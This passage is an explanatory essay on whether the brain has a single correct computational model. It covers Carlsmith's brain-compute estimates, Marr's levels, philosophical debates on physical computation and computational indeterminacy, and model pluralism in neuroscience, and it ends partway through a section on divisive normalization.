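# Is there one correct computational model of the brain, and what does the answer do to estimates of the brain's computing power?

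## Neurons, algorithms and operations per second

A computational model of the brain is a set of equations, or a program, that calculates what some part of the nervous system does with the signals it receives. Neuroscientists build these models at very different levels of detail. Some simulate single molecules, others simulate ion channels, whole neurons or populations of neurons, and a few describe an entire task with a short equation. Neuroscientists and philosophers have long asked whether one of these models is the correct account of how the brain works or several are equally legitimate. The question also matters for estimating how powerful a computer must be to match a human brain, because people often make these estimates by choosing a model and counting the arithmetic needed to run it. Their answers differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), depending largely on the model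 they choose.

### How neurons signal

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives electrical and chemical signals. It has a cell body, branching extensions called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and one long projection called the axon that carries signals away. The axon splits near its end, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse, which is typically on a dendrite and has a very narrow gap between the two cells.

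Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep different concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions inside and outside the cell. The difference produces a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential. The membrane also holds ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when they are open. If the membrane potential reaches a threshold, a set of these channels opens, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap to the receiving cell and opens channels there. The receiving cell's voltage then moves a little towards or away from its own threshold.

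Modellers often summarise the expected size of that push in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists link these changes to learning and memory. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". Most estimates of the brain's computing power count these events.

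This textbook account is incomplete. Neurotransmitter release is random, so a spike sometimes releases nothing. Neurons also release neuromodulators, chemicals that affect whole groups of cells, and some neurons pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses. Neurons' electric fields may also influence their neighbours. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may contribute to its tasks as well as its upkeep. A modeller has to decide which of these to include, and most of them increase the number of operations the model requires.

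The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains, using the same technique, gave an average of 67 billion, with a range for the mean of about 61 to 73 billion. Even the extremes of these two ranges differ by less than a factor of two. Roberto Lent, whose group made the later count, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), citing the difficulty of post-mortem research, though he too recommended using it with caution.

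Synapses are harder to count. Carlsmith uses 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron and a total between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) lists published averages from 1,000 to nearly 30,000 per neuron. The highest average comes from small blocks of cortex containing 158 neurons and about 4.5 million synapses. Nowinski combines the lowest and highest published counts of neurons and synapses to get totals from 1.5 × 10¹³ to about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapses, a factor of roughly 140.

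Carlsmith notes that among estimates that share the simplest model of a synapse, most of the variation comes from differences in synapse count and firing rate. The full range of published estimates is far wider than these differences can explain. The rest of the variation comes from how much calculation each modeller assigns to an event in the brain, and from which events the modeller chooses to include.

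### Counting operations in a brain that does no arithmetic

A floating-point number is a number that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation, as a string of digits multiplied by a base raised to some power. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

Nothing in a neuron does this, but Carlsmith's estimates assume only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the tasks the brain performs. The figure therefore describes the computer. Carlsmith compares this to a town that wants a second bridge and has a pile of bricks, but the only bridge it knows is made of steel. The steel bridge has no bricks to count, but an engineer can still work out how many bricks would do the same job and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough. A cleverer design might need fewer.

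In the simplest model of a synapse, each arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's membrane potential by an amount equal to the synaptic weight. A program can reproduce that with one addition, which is one FLOP, so simulating the input to a neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, takes 1,000 FLOP/s. But the channels at a real synapse open and close over some milliseconds, and a modeller may think the timing of this affects when the neuron fires. If the program instead updates each synapse every millisecond, at ten operations per update, the same neuron receiving the same spikes takes 10 million FLOP/s, or 10,000 times as much.

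Even very large brain models contain simplifications. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) sets the density of synapses at 660 million per cubic millimetre everywhere in the cortex. Once the connections between populations of neurons are set, the model assigns synapses at random among the possible pairs of neurons, so a neuron can connect to itself. These simplifications may not matter in a study of average activity, but they could invalidate a study of what a particular circuit has learned.

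FLOP/s is also only one part of computing power. A machine needs memory, and it needs to move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synaptic weight in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step. Carlsmith sets such problems aside by assuming that the machine has enough of these other resources.

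### Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, gave neuroscientists the vocabulary they still use for these choices. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he argued that researchers must understand the nervous system at four nearly independent levels. He later reduced them to three: the task and the reason for it, the algorithm, and the physical implementation.

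A cash register shows the difference. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because any shopper would insist on certain rules: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for them in two separate piles doesn't change it either, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these rules define addition, however the machine carries it out.

An algorithm needs a way to write the numbers and a procedure for combining them. The register may use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum passes nine. A binary register would go through different steps and reach the same total. The implementation can also vary. The decimal procedure can run on gears or transistors, and a child adding with a pencil may be following it too.

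The levels constrain one another only loosely, because several algorithms can usually perform the same task and several kinds of hardware can usually run the same algorithm. Someone who says that the register adds and someone who says that it turns gears are not disagreeing. This is the easiest case for model pluralism, the view that several models of one system can be equally legitimate because they serve different purposes or describe different levels. By itself, it does not support pluralism within a level, where a person can be wrong about, for example, whether a particular register works in decimal or binary. Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation also resist treating the levels as separate layers. They see the levels as simplified views of one integrated mechanism, so a single multilevel model might still be the correct one.

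### Four claims about a correct model

Discussions of "the right model of the brain" tend to run together four claims:

- A brain has exactly one correct computational description. Such a description would be a privileged model: the correct account of how the system performs its tasks, and not merely one useful account among several.
- One description is best for a given purpose. A pharmacologist may need ion channels in the model, while a psychologist predicting reaction times may do better without them. Both can be right even if no model is privileged.
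- Experiments could find the description. This is the problem of identifiability, whether the available data could, even in principle, single out one model from its rivals.
- The description fixes one FLOP/s figure.

There could be one correct model that researchers are unable to identify. They cannot yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, or stimulate them all, and they do not know what task most circuits outside the sensory and motor periphery perform. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts.

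The claim about FLOP/s can be false even when the other claims are true. Marr's paper suggests an example. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. A digital computer can calculate one with an algorithm called the fast Fourier transform, while a laser and photographic plates can produce one optically, all at once. Suppose a sealed box uses a laser to transform a row of 1,024 brightness values once a second. Suppose also that "it computes a Fourier transform, by optical means" is the only correct computational description of the box, that it is also the best description for an engineer who wants to replace the box, and that she can confirm it by opening the lid.

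She still has no FLOP/s figure, because light passing through the box multiplies no numbers. To get one, she must choose a program. If she works directly from the definition of the transform, each of the *N* outputs is a weighted sum of all *N* inputs, which takes *N*² multiplications, or 1,048,576 for her 1,024 values. The fast Fourier transform reuses intermediate results and takes about (*N*/2) log₂ *N*, or 5,120. (These are multiplications of complex numbers, each worth a few FLOPs.) Both programs give the same outputs, but the first takes about 200 times as many multiplications. If she simulates the light wave itself, the number of operations depends on how finely she divides up space and has no upper limit.

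She could ask for the program that uses the fewest operations. That would give her one number, but it would be a fact about Fourier transforms, and studying the optics might not help her find it. Or she could ask for a program whose steps resemble what the light does, but then she would have to say how closely. Either way, she would be adding a condition that wasn't in the description of the box.

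If several rival models of a circuit all needed roughly the same number of operations, researchers could make a rough estimate without deciding which model was correct.

### Why the question arose from a report on computing power

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It funds work on risks from advanced AI and wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. Earlier forecasters, notably Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had emphasised the date when affordable hardware would match the brain's computing power. The standard objection is that hardware is useless without software, which may be very hard to create. Open Philanthropy wanted a brain-based figure for a narrower purpose. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was studying the cost of training various kinds of AI systems, and she used the figure as one input because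 the computation needed to run a system is relevant to estimating the computation needed to train it.

Carlsmith's background is in philosophy. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and published notes of conversations after the experts approved them. He did not try to make the group representative, and thought it plausible that his way of finding people favoured those sympathetic to lower computing requirements.

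Carlsmith asked whether there is a number *F* such that *F* FLOP/s is enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can perform. A task here is a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. This definition excludes consciousness and personal identity to the extent that they consist in something other than inputs and outputs. As a stand-in for *F*, he often discusses the FLOP/s needed to run a task-functional model, which reproduces the brain's task performance, whatever the model's inner workings.

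Carlsmith estimated the number in four ways. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's biological mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to erase information. The communication method, which he treats only briefly, uses the brain's capacity to move information.

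The experts started from different defaults. Some began with simple models that had enjoyed some success and asked for strong reasons to add anything. Others began with the brain's biophysical complexity and wanted strong reasons to believe that a simplification kept everything that mattered. Because the evidence is so thin, the choice of default strongly influences the conclusion. Carlsmith responded by separating the question of how to do neuroscience from the question of how to bet now on where it will end up, and addressed the second.

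The phrase "the brain's FLOP/s" sounds like the name of a quantity that could be measured. Some of the experts doubted that any one model of the brain is privileged, and if they are right, there is no single correct model to run to find that quantity. Carlsmith also had a problem with the phrase itself. In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he returns to the steel bridge and asks how many bricks would be "equivalent" to it. The question has no answer until the person asking says what the bricks are for. He therefore looked for computing budgets big enough to do the brain's tasks, without requiring them to be equivalent to the brain or as small as possible.

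## Whether a physical system performs one computation or several

Philosophers disagree about whether the physical facts about an object settle what it computes. Some have argued that they settle almost nothing, because nearly any object runs nearly any program. If so, saying that a brain performs a particular computation would tell us nothing about the brain, since a rock would perform it too. Most philosophers who have replied reject this claim, but their replies do not rule out the weaker claim that some objects compute two different things at once, which is harder to refute.

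### Rocks and walls that run programs

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine defined by a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. One example alternates forever between two states, A and B. Roughly, a physical object implements an automaton if someone can match the object's physical states to the automaton's states so that they follow one another in the right order. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that by this standard, every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input.

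Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof that an object such as a rock implements any such automaton. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity constantly affect it. He divided the seven minutes into one-minute intervals and called the rock's conditions in them s₁ to s₇. He then defined state *a* as s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and state *b* as s₂, s₄ or s₆, so the rock goes through the sequence *abababa*. If *a* stands for A and *b* for B, the rock has run the automaton. The same method works for an automaton with more states.

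In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any the brain runs. Searle thought the deeper problem was that being a 0 or a 1, unlike having mass, is not a physical property, so an observer has to assign the 0s and 1s from outside.

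Putnam was arguing against the theory that a mind is a kind of program, and Searle against the theory that the brain is a digital computer, but their arguments would have much wider consequences. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, points out that computer scientists work hard to find efficient ways of solving problems such as factoring a number into primes. If Putnam and Searle were right, a rock would be solving the problem by the slow method and the fast one at the same time. Counting the operations in a rock, or in a brain, would then be pointless, because any number would be correct.

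### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objected that Putnam's rock goes through the right sequence only once, and by luck. To implement an automaton, an object must go from state *a* to state *b* reliably, however it came to be in *a*. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that isn't on Putnam's list. An automaton also has rules that a particular run never uses. A calculator that has just added 2 and 3 is running an addition program partly because it would have shown 9 if someone had typed 4 and 5. Putnam's method matches nothing in the rock to these unused rules.

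Chalmers then found a way around his own requirement. Suppose the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably passes through a series of states) and a dial (any part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it). By matching combinations of clock and dial readings to the automaton's states, he could make the rock satisfy every rule, used or unused. He concluded that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe anything as complicated as a mind.

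Adding inputs helps because the next state then depends on them, but Chalmers found a way around this too. If a machine that prints zero for every number it receives is given a dial and a part that records every input, then by his definition it also implements an automaton that checks whether each number is prime and prints zero whatever the result.

His solution was to require internal structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state consists of several components, and rules specify how each component's next value depends on the current values of the others. An object implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate physical region and the rules hold for every combination of values. Ordinary rocks have nothing like this organisation. An object could still fake this organisation if every region recorded the previous contents of all the regions, but with three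 components, for example, it would have to triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

Chalmers admitted his definition was imperfect. It still lets in those impossibly large fakes. He wanted to exclude them by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but he couldn't say exactly what "uniform" should mean. The definition may also exclude some real computers, because a computer with virtual memory moves an item of data between physical locations. Shagrir reports that other critics want further limits on which physical states a person may group together. Shagrir still thinks Chalmers has done enough to shift the burden of proof, and knows of nobody who has shown that a rock meets the stricter conditions.

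Philosophers also dispute whether it matters what an object would have done under other conditions. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open system implements an automaton's trace, which is the series of states the automaton goes through on one run. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin about whether blocking a brain connection that was not in use at the time would change the person's conscious experience. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that a brain is conscious because it runs the right program. It matters much less for Carlsmith's question, which concerns performance on tasks, because a machine that gives the right answer only to the inputs it happened to receive can't do the task.

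Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that every wall runs every program, but he still held that an observer must assign the computational states. Chalmers replied that whether an object implements a particular automaton is an objective matter. He also accepted that one object can implement many automata, and he expected the brain to implement a large number, depending on which part a researcher looks at and in how much detail. He thought the researcher's purpose could determine which one to use. His defence of computation against Putnam is therefore compatible with there being more than one correct computational model of the brain.

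### A gate that computes both AND and OR

Chalmers's examples of multiple computation mostly involve different parts of an object or different amounts of detail. Shagrir describes a case in which the part and its voltages stay the same. An electronic component with two inputs and one output responds to three ranges of voltage: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. A logic gate works with only two values, 0 and 1, so an engineer using the component as a logic gate must count the middle range as either 0 or 1.

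| Inputs (in either order) | Output | Low and middle are 0, high is 1 | Low is 0, middle and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **Function computed** | | **AND** | **OR** |

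If the engineer groups the middle range with the low one, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If she groups it with the high range, the gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Each description is right on every row, including inputs that nobody has yet applied, so the gate meets Chalmers's requirement under both. Both groupings put neighbouring voltages together, as ordinary digital electronics does, so neither is contrived in the way that Putnam's *a* and *b* are.

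More measurements would not help the engineer choose between the two descriptions, because she already knows how the gate responds to every input, and both descriptions follow from that. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy, meaning that the physical facts about a system do not determine which function it computes. It differs from the usual scientific problem of having too little data to tell which of two theories is true.

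Two voltage ranges are enough to make a gate's computation indeterminate. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means "true" and low means "false", the gate computes AND. If low means "true" and high means "false", it computes OR, because the output is low whenever at least one input is low. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

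According to *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, by Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, the two gates are ambiguous for different reasons. With three voltages, the engineer has to decide which physical states to group together, whereas with two she already has the groups and has to decide what they stand for. This second kind, indeterminacy of interpretation, also affects quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a device takes inputs of 2 and 3 and gives 5. It seems to be adding, but if every number *x* stands for 2 to the power *x*, the inputs are 4 and 8, the output is 32, and the device is multiplying. A slide rule works this way, since the user adds two lengths and reads the result as a product on the printed scale.

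Some functions don't have this ambiguity. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it still computes NOT if we swap the labels. Fresco and colleagues show that such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs, they make up only 1 in 65,536 of the possible functions on 0s and 1s, and a neuron may have thousands of inputs. But this calculation treats every possible function as equally likely, and we have no reason to think evolution picked the brain's functions at random. Fresco and colleagues claim only that anyone who thinks large systems avoid indeterminacy now has to explain why.

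### A neuron that adds or multiplies

Fresco and colleagues' main biological example is a neuron in the locust called the lobula giant movement detector, which helps the insect escape from approaching objects. The neuron fires faster as an object approaches, and its firing peaks when the object reaches a certain apparent size. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his collaborators have studied this neuron for more than 20 years. They wanted to know whether the neuron adds or multiplies the object's angular size (how much of the locust's view it fills) and its angular velocity (how fast that size is growing).

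Gabbiani's group found that sums of the two quantities could not reproduce the neuron's firing, and they concluded that the neuron multiplies them. Their evidence suggests that it does this by adding logarithms. The dendrites compress the incoming signals, the compressed signals add where the dendrites meet, and the part of the axon that produces spikes applies something close to an exponential. This gives a product because the exponential of log *x* + log *y* is *xy*. The fit is only approximate, since one of the two signals follows an S-shaped curve instead of a logarithm.

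Fresco and colleagues argue that what the meeting point of the dendrites computes depends on what the incoming voltages stand for. It adds numbers if the voltages stand for the numbers themselves, and multiplies them if the voltages stand for their logarithms. When the locust is avoiding a collision, the structures before and after the meeting point use the product, but in some other task, different structures could use the sum. Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains may often save resources by using one structure for several computations in this way, though they do not try to present evidence for it.

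In this example, only the description of one part of the neuron in isolation is indeterminate. Anyone who accepts Gabbiani's model can still agree on how the voltages combine at the meeting point and on how the whole neuron responds to an approaching object. For the neuron as a whole, "it adds" and "it multiplies" were rival hypotheses that predicted different firing, and experiments favoured one of them, so computational indeterminacy doesn't make every pair of competing models equally good.

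Fresco and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists who have shown that a circuit's behaviour is consistent with a certain function need to do more before using that function to explain what the animal does. Usually this means finding out what supplies the circuit's inputs and what uses its outputs.

### Ways of choosing one answer

Several philosophers think that a system doing a particular job performs one computation, but they disagree about what determines it.

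Joe Dewhurst thinks the gate's physical structure is enough to determine which computation it performs. On his view, that computation is defined by the gate's three voltage ranges and how it responds to them, and AND and OR are interpretations that people add later. This removes the ambiguity, but it makes it very hard for two different machines to perform the same computation. Fresco and colleagues object that, on this view, an AND gate working between 0 and 10 volts would compute a different function from one working between 50 and 100 volts, and neither would compute the same function as an AND gate that runs on water.

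Dimitri Coelho Mollo keeps Dewhurst's idea but replaces the voltages with neutral labels. The gate has three kinds of state, A, B and C, and any device with the same pattern of responses performs the same computation, whether it uses electricity or water. Shagrir objects with the example of a set of sensors that all do their job by computing the same function. Someone later discovers that a few of them also distinguish an extra range of voltage, which plays no part in the job. On Coelho Mollo's account, those few were performing a different computation all along. Coelho Mollo accepts this, because a device with more states can do more things. Shagrir answers that scientists leave such extra abilities out of their explanations. They say, for example, that a visual system detects edges by computing a certain function, whether or not its parts could also do something else. Continuous signals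 make the problem worse, because they can be divided without limit, and any small difference in response could make two neurons computationally different.

Gualtiero Piccinini, who also defends a mechanistic account of computation, considers the larger system that the gate belongs to. On his view, a computing mechanism has a function, meaning a job it does for that system. In an animal, a researcher may be able to identify the computation by tracing signals in from the sense organs and out to the muscles. Shagrir illustrates this with a three-voltage gate that controls an arm. If the arm moves when the output is high and stays still when it is middle or low, the gate computes AND, and we can identify that computation without saying what the voltages mean.

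But suppose closer measurement shows that the middle output moves the arm a little. Someone then has to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, which is the original problem again. It may help to look at what the arm can reach. If only large movements reach apples, perhaps only those count, but if small movements reach small apples, the problem remains. Fresco and colleagues advise looking at neighbouring structures, but they recognise that what those structures compute may also be unclear. They think the search can end if the neighbours are not computing anything, or if the function of the whole system stays the same when the labels are swapped. Otherwise, researchers may have to settle for a relative answer, that this circuit computes one function given that its neighbours compute another.

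A circuit with more than one job poses a further problem for using biological function to identify its computation. Piccinini expects natural mechanisms to use a separate process for each task, so that identifying the task would usually identify the computation. Fresco and colleagues think two sets of neighbouring structures could use the same neuron in different ways at the same time. Neuroscientists would have to study particular circuits to settle this.

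Shagrir's own answer is that the computation depends on content, meaning what the physical states represent. Suppose the three-voltage gate is part of a sensor. If low and middle voltages both represent apples and high voltages represent oranges, the gate computes AND. In different surroundings, middle and high voltages might both represent oranges, and the gate would then compute OR. Changing the content doesn't always change the computation. If the voltages came to represent green and red instead of apples and oranges, they would still be grouped the same way, so the gate would compute the same function.

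This account can settle the question when the arm's movements do not. But it depends on a theory of what makes a physical state represent one thing rather than another, and philosophers have found such a theory very hard to produce. It also means that an unchanged gate can compute AND in one place and OR in another. Shagrir accepts this. In his view, scientists already classify systems by the tasks they perform, and the task is often to represent something correctly.

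Of these accounts, only Dewhurst's and Coelho Mollo's give a system one computational identity regardless of what it is doing. Piccinini and Shagrir think a circuit's computation can change with its job or its surroundings. If either is right, one circuit can have several correct computational descriptions, though a neuroscientist can still be wrong about what it computes during a given task.

### Relabelling and the number of operations

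This ambiguity doesn't necessarily affect a count of operations. An AND gate and an OR gate each perform one logical operation every time they respond, so reinterpreting one as the other doesn't change the total.

The same is true of larger circuits. Shagrir considers a machine that adds two binary digits using an AND gate and an XOR gate. The XOR gate, which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, supplies the last digit of the sum, and the AND gate supplies the digit to carry. If both gates are of the three-voltage kind, an engineer can regroup the voltages and describe the same machine as two OR gates. Under that description, it still has two gates but does not add. Shagrir argues that for any automaton built from logic gates, someone could build a physical system that implements both that automaton and, at the same time, a different one with the same number of gates and the same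 amount of memory.

The equality applies to a program that copies the machine gate by gate, but the shortest programs for the two functions may need different numbers of operations. Both OR gates receive the same two inputs, so they always agree, and a program could compute OR once and use the result twice. Addition needs two operations because the two digits of the answer can differ. But two operations are enough for either function, and Carlsmith was looking for a sufficient number, not the smallest. Indeterminacy about which function a system computes therefore does not by itself make a compute estimate indeterminate.

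Changing how much physical detail the description includes does change the number of operations. Suppose the engineer needs to track all three voltage ranges. She can record each voltage as two binary digits, one showing whether it is high and the other whether it is at least middle. The first digit of the output is the AND of the inputs' first digits, and the second is the OR of their second digits. Her program now takes two operations per gate response instead of one. If she also wants to follow the voltage as it rises and falls, the count grows with every time step, as it did for the synapse.

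Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a component in which the grain matters even without time steps. Its output voltage is the product of its two input voltages. It is an AND gate if an engineer divides the voltages into two ranges, or an OR gate if she reverses the labels, and it is a multiplier if she keeps the exact values. A computer needs one logical operation to imitate the AND gate. To multiply two eight-digit binary numbers by the method taught in schools, it needs 64 AND operations, one for each pair of digits, before adding up the results.

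As with the Fourier transform, agreeing that the locust's neuron multiplies two quantities doesn't settle how many operations to count. A program that follows Gabbiani's account step by step calculates logarithms, adds them and then calculates an exponential, and a computer usually needs several operations for each logarithm or exponential. A program that only has to produce the same result can multiply the two quantities in one operation.

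The physical facts alone also do not settle which influences a model should include. Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that they do not determine, for example, whether a change in temperature is an input to a machine or merely interferes with it. An engineer can ask the designer of a manufactured device which it is, but a brain has no designer.

Fresco and colleagues note that a physical system can be described correctly at several grains, from the macroscopic to the quantum. A modeller who chooses one makes a claim about how the system's inputs and outputs relate at that grain, and experiments can prove the claim wrong. But claims at two different grains can both be true of the same neuron, and the computations they describe can require very different numbers of operations.

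## Whether brain models can be ranked once a purpose is fixed

Among the experts Carlsmith consulted were Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations at the University of Waterloo, and Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford. Both denied that there is a single correct computational model of the brain, and both thought a modeller must decide what a model is for before deciding what to put in it. Their view leaves open whether one model would be best for a given purpose.

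According to Open Philanthropy's summary *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), Eliasmith thought that nobody can explain how the brain works without knowing exactly what the question is. He also saw no privileged level of biological detail, because every model is wrong to some extent. But he said a modeller can list the functions a model must reproduce and specify how closely it must match human behaviour, anatomy and physiology. He described his own work as an attempt to meet such a specification.

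Cao gave similar reasons in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019). She could imagine many computational models of the brain, each reproducing some of its behaviour in some circumstances, within some margin of error. To find out which biological processes matter, a modeller first has to choose a relation between inputs and outputs and say how the outputs must be produced. She also thought neuroscientists were not clear enough about what they mean by saying that the brain computes.

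They differed more over how much biology a model would need. Eliasmith's simulation SPAUN has 6.5 million model neurons and performs various perceptual and motor tasks. He expected a brain-sized version with roughly the same detail per neuron, perhaps with more complicated dendrites, to match human cognitive performance. Cao was more cautious. She said that engineers shield a transistor's voltage from physical disturbances, whereas the brain exploits its own biochemistry. The brain needs no extra resources for its proteins to interact, but simulating those interactions takes a lot of computation. A model containing only the processes that matter for some set of tasks might need little computation, but she knew of no principled way to identify those processes.

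### Eliasmith's case for one kind of description

Nine years before the interview, Eliasmith had argued that one kind of description of the brain is better than the others. Eliasmith (2010), in *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, compared four:

- Computational descriptions use separate states and rules for moving between them, as in a finite-state automaton.
- Dynamical descriptions, as some cognitive scientists use them, summarise a system's changes over time in a few equations.
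- Statistical descriptions give the probability of one measurement given others.
- Control-theoretic descriptions divide a system into a controller and a "plant" that it steers, as the motor system steers the body.

He thought all four could describe brain function. Noise limits how much information a brain state can carry, so even a finite-state automaton would be powerful enough. To choose among the four, he asked which gave the simplest match between data and theory, the most useful division of the system into parts, and the best account of variability. He wanted a description that identifies mechanisms, so that researchers can predict the effects of interfering with them.

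Control theory did best on these criteria. The variables in a standard neuron model correspond to things an experimenter can measure, such as the resistance of the membrane, and the same mathematics extends to reflexes, navigation and language. A statistical model can predict just as well but explain less. For example, people underestimate speed when contrast is low. Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli predicted people's judgements of speed by working out which speeds each person expected to see, but Eliasmith objected that their model did little to explain how the brain produces the error.

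This is compatible with what he told Carlsmith. In 2010 he was choosing a mathematical language, control theory, which modellers can use to describe a single ion channel or a whole limb. He also introduced his criteria with an "if", and did not claim that they were the only way to define a good description. He did claim that once people agree on a consistent measure of goodness, one description will be best for each class of phenomena. But a consistent measure can produce a tie, and people who agree on several criteria may still weigh them differently. His criteria also reflect a scientist's wish to understand and intervene. Someone who only wants a machine that does what the brain does could accept a model that doesn't meet those criteria.

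### What modellers want

Neuroscientists build models for very different purposes. Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020), in *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, listed twelve goals, including medical usefulness, realism about cells, realism about behaviour, brevity and beauty. In their survey, 113 modellers each scored up to three of their own papers, 251 in all, on every goal from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (absolutely essential). Interpretability had the highest average score and medical usefulness the lowest, but scores varied widely between papers. Modellers could also use the same technique for different purposes. Gunnar Blohm and Konrad Kording had both modelled movement with linear-systems theory, but Blohm cared most about behaviour and simple mathematics, while Kording wanted the optimal solution to a problem.

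Kording and colleagues recruited people for their informal survey through personal emails, mailing lists and Twitter. They concede that differences in how people understood the questions may have exaggerated the variety. They also doubt that the field could agree on one ranking of models, citing Arrow's theorem, which concerns the difficulty of combining several people's rankings into one that is fair to all of them. That difficulty affects a community with many goals, but it doesn't stop one person with one goal from ranking models.

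Neuroscientists also ask different kinds of question. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes descriptive models, which summarise what happens, mechanistic models, which show how parts produce it, and normative models, which explain why it happens by reference to a goal. The same equations can belong to more than one group. In the integrate-and-fire model, for example, a neuron adds up its inputs until it reaches a threshold, then fires and resets. A researcher can use this model to describe the membrane potential, or as a mechanism that turns a neuron's inputs into spikes.

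A ranking of models can reverse even between two scientific goals, such as prediction and understanding. Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that neuroscientists who replace traditional models with artificial intelligence gain predictive accuracy but lose understanding. If she is right, the model that best predicts a neuron's response may be a poor choice for explaining it.

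These differences explain why many models coexist, but one model could still be privileged, because many models would also coexist while scientists were still looking for the right one. Veit (2019), in *Model Pluralism*, attributes an argument of this kind to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who suggested that scientists can divide the work of finding the correct theory by pursuing different theories. Veit rejects the idea that scientists should eventually do without this variety.

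Almost everyone accepts that different phenomena need different models, and many philosophers accept that different aspects of one phenomenon do too. Veit's strong pluralism adds that for almost any aspect of a phenomenon, scientists need several models to achieve a single goal. On this view, one model is usually not enough even once the goal is fixed. But Veit is writing about what scientists need in order to explain and predict. Someone who wants a computer to perform the brain's tasks needs only one program that works, even if scientists need several models to understand the brain.

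### One equation, several mechanisms

Divisive normalization shows how a model can be right about what a circuit does without specifying how. A neuron that normalizes divides its own input by the combined activity of a group of neighbours. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger, in *Normalization as a canonical neural computation* (2012), found the same pattern in vision, in the fruit fly's sense of smell and in other systems. They called it a canonical computation, meaning a standard operation that brains apply in many places for different purposes. A common form of the equation is:

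*R*ᵢ = *γ* *D*ᵢⁿ / (*σ*ⁿ + Σₖ *D*ₖⁿ)

*R*ᵢ is the firing rate of neuron *i*, and *D*ᵢ is its drive, the input it receives before normalization. The sum covers every neuron in the group, including neuron *i*. The constant *γ* scales the response, *σ* determines how strong the drive must be before the response levels off, and the exponent *n* is often about 2.

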